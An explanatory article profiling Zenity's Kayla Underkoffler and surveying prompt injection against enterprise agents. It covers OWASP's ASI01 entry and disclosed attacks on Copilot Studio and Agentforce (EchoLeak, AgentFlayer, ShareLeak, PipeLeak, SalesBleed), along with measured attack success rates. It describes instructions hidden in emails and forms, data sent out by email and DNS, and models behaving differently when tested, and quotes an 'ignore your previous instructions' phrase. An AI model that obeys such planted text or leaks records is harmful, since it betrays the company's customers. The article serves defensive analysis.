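# Kayla Underkoffler on prompt injection against enterprise AI agents

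## Who is Kayla Underkoffler, and what is prompt injection?

Kayla Underkoffler is Director of AI Security and Policy Advocacy at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to data and tools so it can take actions as well as write text. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into the text a language model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of its owner's. If the model can only write, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer, but an agent can also send mail, change records and move data, so the attack can lead to theft or sabotage.

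In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten major security risks of agents. Underkoffler led the work on its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), which covers attacks that change an agent's goals.

### From vulnerability scanning to AI agents

Before working in security, Underkoffler spent four years as a Marine in the Quantico Marine Corps Band, according to *Kayla Underkoffler*, a short contributor biography from Dark Reading. She then began a business degree, but found that the courses repeated what she had learned from leading Marines and switched to management information systems with a minor in cybersecurity. She described this change to Briones in *Hack My Career*, an interview for a series about the staff of HackerOne, her employer at the time. She went on to do two internships,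 one with a manufacturer in Pennsylvania and one with a non-profit technology hub for Special Operations Command in Tampa. The second became her first full-time civilian job.

Then Disney hired her as a security engineer for its parks and resorts. Her manager handed her the vulnerability scanning, which means running software that probes a company's machines for weaknesses. It was not a popular job. When something broke, colleagues blamed the scanner first, and when an incident loomed they asked when anyone had last scanned the machine in question. She told Briones that she had feared breaking something and costing the company real money. (It is tempting to hear an echo of this in her later advice on agents, which starts from finding out what a company has running.)

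After Disney, Underkoffler went to HackerOne, which organises crowdsourced security, in which outside hackers look for flaws in an organisation's systems and report them. She led its Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open-source software. In May 2024 the US General Services Administration appointed her to the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee. HackerOne (2024) announced that she and 14 other members would advise on FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services.

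Her employer's biography, Zenity's *Kayla Underkoffler*, summarises her career as vulnerability management, security operations, crowdsourced security and, most recently, the security and governance of agents. Her background is that of a practitioner and policy advocate rather than a discoverer of new attacks, which is work other people do at Zenity. In the HackerOne interview she said that security needs generalists who organise and communicate as much as it needs deep specialists, and her current job fits that description of a generalist.

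Zenity has a direct commercial stake in the problem she writes about. Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*, reported for Fortune on 3 August 2026 that the company had raised $125 million. It then had 230 employees. Its product monitors what an agent does in real time and can block or alter actions that depart from the agent's original purpose. Underkoffler's December 2025 blog post on the OWASP list, Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, is partly an advertisement for that product. She gives a remedy for each of the ten risks, and four of the remedies describe Zenity's own technology. The post ends by inviting readers to get in touch. She also cited SoftBank's ambition to put a billion agents into production as a sign of where business was heading. By the following August, SoftBank was an investor in Zenity and a customer.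 An author in this position can be expected to rate the danger high and consider monitoring products necessary, so her claims need support from people who do not sell them.

### What an enterprise agent does

A customer-service agent might read incoming email and query customer records. Its maker writes standing instructions in ordinary prose, telling it to be polite, answer questions about orders, and give people only their own details. When an email arrives, the software around the model combines the standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the body of the email into one text. The model processes all of it and outputs a tool call, which is a request to an outside function. In this case, it might request the record that matches the sender's address. Ordinary software runs the query and appends the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and outputs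 another tool call, perhaps to send a reply, and this repeats until the job is done.

Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes an agent in much the same way in the slide deck *Agentic Security*, as a language model with a local memory that makes decisions over several steps and uses those decisions to control tools. Sotiropoulos contrasts this with the older company chatbot, which can consult company data but adapts very little.

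Companies can now build such agents without a programmer, using little or no code, on platforms such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. An employee describes the job in plain language, picks the data the agent may consult and the actions it may take, and switches it on. In May 2026 Underkoffler argued in a post for Zenity, *Your AI Agent Inventory Is Incomplete*, that employees now do this at scale and often without any security review.

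Her figures come from Zenity's clients. Pharmaceutical companies in the Fortune 50 found more than 2,000 instances of agents shared across their whole organisations, and people who are not professional developers had built 82% of them. Fortune 50 financial firms found more than 150,000 "resources" tied to agents and automations. The summary at the top of her post applies the 82% to these resources, but in the body it refers only to the pharmaceutical example. A resource is not necessarily an agent, and Zenity's clients are not a random sample. The figures are good evidence that some very large companies have many agents and related resources, but they are weak evidence about the typical firm.

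Underkoffler calls this the new shadow IT, after the term for software that staff use without the IT department's approval, but she thinks the comparison understates the problem. When an employee moves files through an unapproved file-sharing account, a security team can see it and roughly judge the possible damage. An agent with broad permissions can read from one system, act in another and start a process in a third, all in one session with nobody watching. In her example, which is close to the customer-service agent above, prompt injection takes over an agent with wide access to customer records, and the agent leaks them in portions too small to set off the usual alarms. She presents this as a scenario and names no company where it happened.

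### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Suppose the company also puts its customer-service agent in a chat window on its website. A visitor tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and print another customer's address. This is direct prompt injection, in which the person talking to the agent types instructions meant to override its maker's.

Now suppose the attacker emails the support address instead of using the chat window. The top of the message asks about a late parcel. Further down, maybe in white letters on a white background, a paragraph tells the agent to look up the last fifty customers and forward their details to an outside mailbox. When the agent reads the email, that paragraph becomes part of the same stretch of text as its standing instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing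 its work. If the attack succeeds, the model outputs one tool call to the database and one to the mail system, and the agent may well have permission to make both.

The distinction between direct and indirect injection is a little blurry. A customer's email is both a message to the agent and content the agent processes. It makes sense to count it as indirect, because the agent is working through the inbox on the company's behalf and the same hidden paragraph could also appear in an attached document or on a web page. Sotiropoulos draws a similar line between injections that overwrite the standing instructions and those that manipulate input from external sources.

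Emily Wise, a colleague of Underkoffler's at Zenity, considers indirect prompt injection the harder problem. Wise points out in *Prompt Injection 101* that the attacker doesn't need to touch the company's interface and only has to influence something that an agent will eventually read. Putting the chat window behind a login doesn't prevent this, because the company still has to accept email from strangers.

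Underkoffler outlined the history of prompt injection in a Zenity blog post, *Reflections from the AI Agent Security Summit in San Francisco*. She dates the first public description of the attack to September 2022, when it was a way to make language models produce text they weren't supposed to. Three years later, she wrote, it could blur the line between information security and physical security. She was reporting on a talk by Ben Nassi, who wants the field to call the whole family of attacks "promptware", and she found his argument convincing.

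### How OWASP made its list

OWASP already had a top ten for applications built on language models, with prompt injection in first place. In February 2025 its Agentic Security Initiative began publishing separate guidance on agents, including a catalogue of threats and a guide to modelling them. The new top ten builds on that work. Besides goal hijacking, its entries include misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of an agent's credentials, false information planted in an agent's memory, and rogue agents.

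In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote, "These are not theoretical risks." They named an incident for six of the ten entries, but not for credential abuse, forged messages between agents, cascading failures or people's misplaced trust in agents. For Agent Goal Hijack, the incident is EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt made Microsoft's Copilot leak data.

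Estimates of how many people worked on the list differ. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. Modalavalasa (2025), a contributor from another security vendor, reports over 100 people in *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*. Both can be right if the larger figure includes everyone who commented on a draft. Sotiropoulos's slides name some of the organisations in the public consultation, including the US standards agency NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan.

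An expert review board of eleven people gave additional oversight. Its members came from organizations including NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco. One was Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, Underkoffler's employer. Another was Chris Hughes, whom Zenity introduced as its vice president of security strategy when it advertised its *Ask Me Anything* webinar the next month. Most of the reviewers had no visible tie to Zenity, but the review was not wholly independent of the company.

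An entry lead, as the title suggests, takes charge of one of the ten entries and steers its text through drafting and review. Underkoffler describes herself as a core contributor to the list and the entry lead for ASI01. Two outside sources support this. Sotiropoulos's slides list her among the nine people on the initiative's core team, and Modalavalasa also names her as entry lead for ASI01. Infosecurity Magazine's profile *Kayla Underkoffler* goes further, crediting her with "helping define multiple risk categories". That may be true of her contributions in general, but she claims to lead only one entry.

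ASI01 is the work of a group, not of Underkoffler alone, so a sentence from the OWASP entry can't be quoted as her opinion without other evidence that she holds it. The entry's name also seems to have changed, since one diagram in Sotiropoulos's slides still has "Agent Behavior Hijack", apparently left over from a draft.

### Her writing and talks

Zenity's website has thirteen posts under her name. Most cover conferences or policy in Washington, and only two matter much for prompt injection. Her post on the OWASP list has five sentences on ASI01. She traces the weakness to agents that "cannot reliably distinguish instructions from context" and calls for monitoring what an agent intends. Her post on agent inventories mentions prompt injection once, in the scenario about customer records.

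After a 2025 meetup on AI safety in New York, Underkoffler wrote for Zenity that security people usually ask what an agent did, while it is mostly AI safety researchers who ask why. She wanted the two groups to work together before their habits were set. After the March 2026 RSA Conference, a large security trade event, she complained in a post for Zenity that people who work on AI governance were still concentrating on models when companies were already running agents. She wrote that every agent a company deploys before the standards catch up adds to a "security debt".

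Her public appearances are easier to find than her own arguments, because she has often been the host or moderator, a role that mostly involves asking questions. She moderated a panel of security leaders at Zenity's *The Industry’s First AI Agent Security Summit* (2025) in New York, and she was master of ceremonies at the San Francisco summit that October. Zenity offers video of both, including 17 sessions from San Francisco in *AI Agent Security Summit in San Francisco (On Demand)*. On 28 January 2026 she moderated the webinar on the OWASP list, with Bargury, Hughes and Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's generative AI project, as panelists. Zenity has put that recording online without a transcript. She was also due to speak with the rest of the core team at a workshop during RSA week, according to an agenda published by OWASP (2026), and her own post confirms that she took the stage.

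Underkoffler's most relevant talk on prompt injection was in London on 10 December 2025, the day the list came out. She gave it at OWASP's *GenAI Security Project, Agentic AI Summit, Europe* (2025), an afternoon of short talks and panels that drew about 400 people to a Docklands hotel near the Black Hat Europe conference. OWASP's livestream page, *GenAI Security Agentic Security Summit, Europe*, has no transcript, and the written account of her session is second-hand. It comes from Modalavalasa, who reports that she walked the audience through real incidents behind the list. The only incident Modalavalasa names is research on zero-click data theft, which works without the victim opening or clicking anything. That research came from Straiker, Modalavalasa's own company, which is presumably why it was mentioned.

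## How can text in an email, document or form take over an agent?

In her post for Zenity on the OWASP list, Underkoffler wrote that attackers who use prompt injection ultimately want to redirect what an agent does, not only manipulate a model's outputs. They can do this because, as she notes, agents can't reliably tell instructions from context.

Strictly speaking, an agent's behaviour is also output, since a tool call is text that the model writes. The difference is that ordinary software then carries out the call.

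### What ASI01 covers

ASI01's central claim is very close to one that Underkoffler has signed. As Fidelis Security, a security vendor, quotes it, an agent "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacker-controlled content". The definition covers attacks that change an agent's objectives, the tasks it selects or how it makes decisions. Attackers can do this by typing prompts or through misleading tool outputs, forged messages from other agents, or outside data they have altered. The entry's older name, which OWASP (2025) still used in the press release for the list, had "behavior" in place of "goal", and that fits her emphasis rather well.

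EchoLeak, OWASP's real-world example for the entry, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Aim Labs, a research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) treats it as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen other products. In that attack, someone gets instructions into text that the system reads. The system then looks up private data and writes it into the address of a link to a server the attacker controls. The user usually has to click the link, but EchoLeak required no click. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 2025.

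Goal hijacking can also be subtler than this. Lakera, another security vendor, illustrates the entry with a document that slightly shifts an agent's priorities and a calendar invitation that changes which task it picks. In such cases, the attacker only has to change how the agent interprets its instructions, not override them. For instance, an agent that compares suppliers might keep doing so but rank one too high, which would be much harder to notice than a stolen customer list.

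### From a planted sentence to a tool call

In the customer-service example, the software around the model joins the email about a late parcel, including its hidden paragraph, to the maker's instructions. Such software usually labels the parts to show which came from the maker and which from outside, but the labels are also part of the text. Training makes a model likely to give more weight to the parts labelled as the maker's, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore commands in the rest. Most software doesn't have this problem. For example, a spreadsheet program can open a file with the word "delete" in a cell without deleting anything.

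The model then works out its next step from the whole text. According to Lakera, documents, emails and tool outputs all enter the same layer of language that shapes the agent's plan. The hidden paragraph may not even seem to contradict the maker's instructions to look up orders and send helpful replies, because it also tells the agent to look up orders, but to send them somewhere else.

If the plan now includes the attacker's task, the tool calls that follow run with the agent's permissions. The database receives a well-formed request from an account authorized to make it, so nothing looks wrong. The attacker has not stolen a password or logged in to anything. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called the model a "confused deputy" in VentureBeat's report *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). In security, a confused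 deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The agent's permissions therefore limit the damage. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and some way to send data out. The customer-service agent has all of these and would be of little use without them. (Sabotage needs less, since an attacker who only wants to corrupt records doesn't need to get anything out.)

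The attack described so far lasts only as long as one job. In a comment on ASI06, OWASP's entry on poisoned memory, Underkoffler wrote that long-term memory can turn a momentary injection into a persistent compromise that is hard to detect. Many agents save notes, which the software adds to the text at the start of later jobs. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent save a note that a certain outside address belongs to the auditors. The software then adds that note to every later job without the suspicious email it came from, so the attacker doesn't need to write again.

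Her point makes sense given how memory works, but there is less public evidence of it in company agents than of the basic attack. VentureBeat reported that Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for agents, found memory poisoning that persisted across sessions in coding tools. Capsule declined to name the products, so outsiders can't check the finding. The best-documented attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce didn't need memory.

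### Direct injection through a chat window

Tenable, which sells security software, built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and then attacked it. It published Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) on 11 December 2025, the day after the OWASP list came out. (The two are not quite independent. Keren Katz, who co-leads the list, is a senior manager of AI security at Tenable.)

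The agent could create, read and change bookings in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company documents and lists. Tenable filled the file with invented customers and card numbers, and wrote instructions restricting what the agent should do. The researchers attacked through the chat. They first asked the agent which tools it had, and it didn't reveal them. Then they rephrased the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed and described every action it could take.

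Getting the card data took even less effort. Tenable had given the agent an action that retrieves a single booking, expecting this to limit each user to one record at a time. But nothing limited how often the agent could run the action. When the researchers asked for three bookings by number, it ran the action three times and returned the card details for all of them. They also used an injection to make the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0, which worked because the agent's permission to edit bookings included the price field.

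Tenable blames prompt injection for both losses in its headline, but says the request for the card data involved "no tricks, no hacks". The agent fetched bookings by number, and nothing checked whether the person asking owned them. An ordinary website without that check would leak the same data. The free trip is a better example of injection, although an agent that takes bookings from the public shouldn't be able to edit the price field. Tenable's experiment is therefore good evidence that written instructions are a poor substitute for access controls, but only moderate evidence for Underkoffler's claim about hijacked goals.

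It was also a demonstration with no real customers. Tenable does not mention a response from Microsoft, which may have had little to fix because Tenable had chosen the agent's permissions itself.

### Indirect injection by email

McKinsey, the consulting firm, built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio that Microsoft presented as a flagship example on its official YouTube channel. Researchers at Zenity Labs, the research arm of Underkoffler's employer, suspected a problem with the agent and built a simplified replica to attack. *AgentFlayer*, published by Zenity Labs in July 2025, describes the result. The Cloud Security Alliance, which republished the article, credits it to Tamir Ishay Sharbat, so the findings are the work of Underkoffler's colleagues, not her own.

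Like McKinsey's original, the replica started work whenever an email arrived in its inbox, no matter who sent it. The researchers had already emailed it and received the names of its data sources and tools. They then sent a message naming one of the sources, a file of customer account owners, and the agent emailed them the contents. The file had only about ten rows, but they estimated that an agent could leak about 100 at a time.

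The replica could also fetch records from Salesforce, where it kept its customer data. The researchers sent another email with instructions for using that tool and obtained dozens of full records, as many as would fit in one message. This was also a zero-click attack. Zenity Labs describes it as taking the company's entire customer database. That overstates a result of dozens of records from a test system, though a real attacker could presumably have obtained more by sending more emails.

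Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a reward of $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain how the fix worked, but the researchers inferred from their tests that it had mainly added classifiers, programs that try to recognise injections and filter them out before they reach the agent. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity Labs warned that differently worded ones could still succeed. That is plausible, though Zenity sells additional protection and so has a commercial interest in saying it.

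In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an independent writer on Microsoft 365 is also instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, because too many overhype a finding to enhance their company's credentials. The writer took this one seriously because Microsoft's own security team had. That seems sensible, since a vendor has little reason to confirm a flaw in its own product, call it critical and pay for the report unless the attack works. But Microsoft's response doesn't show whether anyone ever used the attack on a real company, and Zenity Labs attacked only its own replica.

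Zenity showed the Copilot Studio attack at the Black Hat USA conference along with attacks on ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Salesforce Einstein and the coding tool Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Some of the other attacks needed one click from the victim.

### Indirect injection by web form

On 15 April 2026 Capsule Security published two attacks, ShareLeak against Copilot Studio and PipeLeak against Agentforce, which both begin with a form. It timed the disclosure to match its public launch and the news that it had raised $7 million, so it had good reason to want attention.

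In ShareLeak, the attacker types instructions into an ordinary SharePoint form field, such as the comments field, and a Copilot Studio agent later processes the submission. According to VentureBeat's report, Capsule found that the platform joined the comment to the agent's instructions without sanitizing it. The planted text also imitated the label that marks a message as coming from the agent's maker. In the test, the agent looked up customer data in the SharePoint lists it could access and emailed it to an outside address through Outlook. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) lists names, addresses and phone numbers among the data at risk.

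Two safeguards failed. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still went out. Data-loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive information leaving a company, raised no alarm because the agent was allowed to send mail through Outlook. In practice, the confused deputy problem means that checking whether an agent has permission to send email can't catch it sending an email it shouldn't.

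Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft applied the patch on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. It also listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Capsule called the listing "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw as a command injection, an older category in which outside input alters a command because the software fails to neutralise special elements. The category fits awkwardly because a malicious English sentence needs no special characters.

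The filter probably failed, and the January patch then stopped the attack as Capsule had described it. Claw Times reported that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", and VentureBeat's headline suggests the same. But the body of VentureBeat's report describes data getting past the safety mechanisms during Capsule's tests, and neither it nor CSO Online mentions a successful attack after the patch.

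ShareLeak was a demonstration too. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives Microsoft's status for the flaw as "Not Exploited", although an attacker would have needed no account and no action by the victim. That status is only mildly reassuring. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros had already asked what an administrator would search for in Copilot's logs, and compared finding one malicious transfer to finding a needle in a haystack. Microsoft has found evidence that people outside research labs try to manipulate AI assistants, including more than 50 prompts written to do so by 31 companies in 14 industries. However, the harm it describes is biased recommendations, which is far less severe than the theft of a whole customer database.

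PipeLeak, also a demonstration, works through the public form that a company uses to collect sales leads. Anyone can fill in the form without logging in, so an attacker can plant instructions there. When an employee later asks an Agentforce agent to review the lead, which is an ordinary part of the job, the agent follows those instructions, retrieves other leads from the customer database and emails them out. The employee sees no sign of this. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the researchers never hit a limit on how much the agent would leak.

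Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could require a human to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that mandatory approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Its stronger argument was that the defaults were insecure. Salesforce was probably right that a carefully configured agent would have asked for approval. But if approval is optional, an agent left on its default settings won't ask for it, and many of the people who build these agents are not security specialists.

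Reports differ on what Salesforce did next. VentureBeat, relying on Capsule, reported that the email route remained open and that Salesforce had issued no public advisory. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that both companies had patched the flaws. A Salesforce statement to VentureBeat, cited by Claw Times, may explain the difference. The company said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. If that is accurate, Salesforce changed the default configuration without dropping its argument about configuration.

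Before PipeLeak, an attack called ForcedLeak also hid instructions in an Agentforce customer's lead form. Noma Security disclosed it in September 2025, and it had a severity score of 9.4. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. PipeLeak got around that fix because it sent the data by email.

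Zenity Labs published a later attack, SalesBleed, in September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that it started from the same kind of form and used DNS, the internet's directory of names, to get past the trusted-address check. Looking up a web address sends the name to a server that the address's owner can control, so data written into the name can reach the owner even if nobody opens the page. The researchers requested company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could typically also reach accounts and contacts. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

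Salesforce's fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed each blocked a route for sending data out. Strangers' text still reaches the agents, because a company can't collect leads from strangers without letting them write to it. Microsoft has the same difficulty with email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks that use emails to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which EchoLeak had also targeted.

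## Why does she think the problem persists, and does the evidence agree?

Microsoft and Salesforce have fixed one injection after another, but researchers keep finding new ones in the same products. Underkoffler's brief explanation, in her OWASP post for Zenity, rests on two premises.

Her first premise is that agents can't reliably separate instructions from context. Her second is that traditional security controls don't cover the parts of an agent where the real risk arises, including planning, memory and tool use. The controls she lists are prompt filtering (screening incoming text for signs of an attack), data-loss prevention, and retrieval hardening (protecting the store of documents a model consults). If both premises are true, the risk remains wherever an agent reads outside content and can act on it.

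That conclusion is an interpretation of her argument. She never calls prompt injection "unsolved" in her OWASP post. Her account of the San Francisco summit covers the attack's history, not whether anyone can fix it, and her post on the New York meetup is about cooperation between researchers. *Inside the Agent Stack*, from her employer Zenity, is blunter and describes prompt injection as "an unsolved weakness" for security teams to manage, not a vulnerability they can fix. Nothing in her own posts conflicts with this.

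### Instructions and data

The best independent support for her first premise comes from David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C compares the attack with SQL injection, an older one that most security professionals know well.

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the user typed. The database then cannot interpret the user's text as a command, however it is worded.

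Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C considers training and labels useful but sees them as attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers have mitigated SQL injection.

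This is close to Underkoffler's premise, and it comes from a government body that doesn't sell monitoring products. But the claim is hedged and limited to current models. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, was less cautious in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted that August: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly agrees, and its agreement carries weight because it has a commercial interest in people trusting agents. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now look less like crude commands and more like social engineering, the tricks con artists use to get people to hand over passwords or money. The post reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about restructuring materials,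 with a to-do list. Further down, it says the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and asks it to submit a name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

A filter has little to catch in such an email, because it contains no phrase like "ignore your previous instructions" and a real colleague might well write something similar. OpenAI reports that "AI firewalls", which try to classify text as malicious before it reaches an agent, usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. The filter would have to detect a lie, often without access to the facts that would expose it.

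The comparison with con artists also supports the opposing view. Human clerks have no built-in boundary between orders and information either, yet most don't give strangers the customer database. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. The missing boundary means that resistance can't be guaranteed, but how often a model will fail has to be measured.

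### What the older controls miss

Underkoffler offers no evidence in her post for the second premise, but some of the documented attacks support it, including ShareLeak, which got past data-loss prevention. Wise's general explanation is that firewalls, data-loss prevention and similar tools inspect network traffic and file behaviour, not the sentences in a model's context. In a demonstration for *Inside the Agent Stack*, Zenity got a malicious prompt past the filters in Microsoft Foundry, another platform for building agents, and extracted sensitive customer data.

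The premise is too broad if it means that checking outgoing data can't help. OpenAI has a check in ChatGPT that looks for information from a conversation about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. This is effectively data-loss prevention, but OpenAI designed it for an agent that may already be following an attacker's instructions. Underkoffler's point holds better for products that companies bought before they had agents, which seem to be the ones she has in mind.

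### Why a good filter can still fail

Suppose a defence stops 92% of injections. If attempts were independent, the chance of ten all failing would be 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so the attacker would get through at least once about 57% of the time. In general, if each try has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 8% per try, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries would be more than 98%. The attacker can try again against the customer-service agent by sending another email.

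Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured the 8% and reported it in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the document that describes the model's safety tests. In the tests, the model operated a computer while automated attackers tried to take it over with injections. With every safeguard on, 8% of first attempts succeeded, and the figure rose to 50% with unlimited attempts.

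Fifty percent is bad, but the figure would have been closer to 100% if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, because they share a target. Against a given model, some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating one that almost never works achieves little.

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had already shown this pattern in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agents that ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. While doing a legitimate job, each agent came across data with a malicious task planted in it. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have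 succeeded. But success rates varied widely between tasks. The agents often downloaded and ran a malicious script, but they carried out an elaborate plan to steal files and demand a ransom much less often.

The simple formula can also understate the risk, since a determined attacker doesn't just repeat the same message. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against the same model, designing them on one set of office tasks and testing them on a separate set. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, which they weren't designed for. The model had looked fairly robust mainly because the earlier tests used attacks that suited other models.

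Retrying carries some risk for the attacker. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give them away early. This only helps companies that log failed tool calls and review the logs.

### Success rates in 2026

More recent figures vary widely with the agent's task. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) draws on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In coding tests, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%.

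By June 2026, several results had improved. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection notably better than Sonnet 4.6. Its larger Mythos 5 got the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, although Anthropic also reported that the model scored between two of its predecessors on coding and computer-use safety tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the same system card, highlights coding tests in which attackers adapted their injections over 200 attempts per scenario. The success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

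These numbers don't all come from the same test, so they don't form a single trend. In coding, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 2.09% of the time against the later Opus 4.8, probably because the attacks had improved, not because the newer model was weaker. Comparisons within one test are more informative, and the fall from 2.09% to 0.41% in the same test is a real gain.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails and forms. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 indirect attempts. Whether a real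 attacker would need 24 emails or many thousands depends on how well the test's attacks represent what a determined person would write.

The previous generation had a similar weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for attacks in the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, pointed to a gap between two robustness scores in OpenAI's June card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but only 0.910 on function calls, which agents use to run their tools. A company that saw only the first score would have been misled about how its agent might behave.

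Most of these tests come from the models' developers, who want the numbers to be low. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has the opposite incentive. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark gives models long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data, plant ransomware or manipulate systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also says its benchmark is the only known one to have had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This claim promotes the benchmark, but it also reflects well on Gemini, because it implies that the attacks in all other known benchmarks failed against it.

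A new model may be less robust than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw the November models become worse at resisting jailbreaks and had to adjust the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests. A jailbreak is a related but different problem, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more suspicious of planted text during a test than at work, its test scores will overstate its robustness. Nobody has shown that this affects injection results, but it is a reason to treat very low failure rates with caution.

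Overall, the measurements support Underkoffler's claim that models can't "reliably" distinguish instructions from context. A model that ignores 97% of planted instructions can usually distinguish them, but a company can't rely on it when strangers choose the text and can keep trying. The measurements don't support the stronger claim that models are helpless or that training makes no difference.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

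A weakness can persist without many people exploiting it. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. The researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

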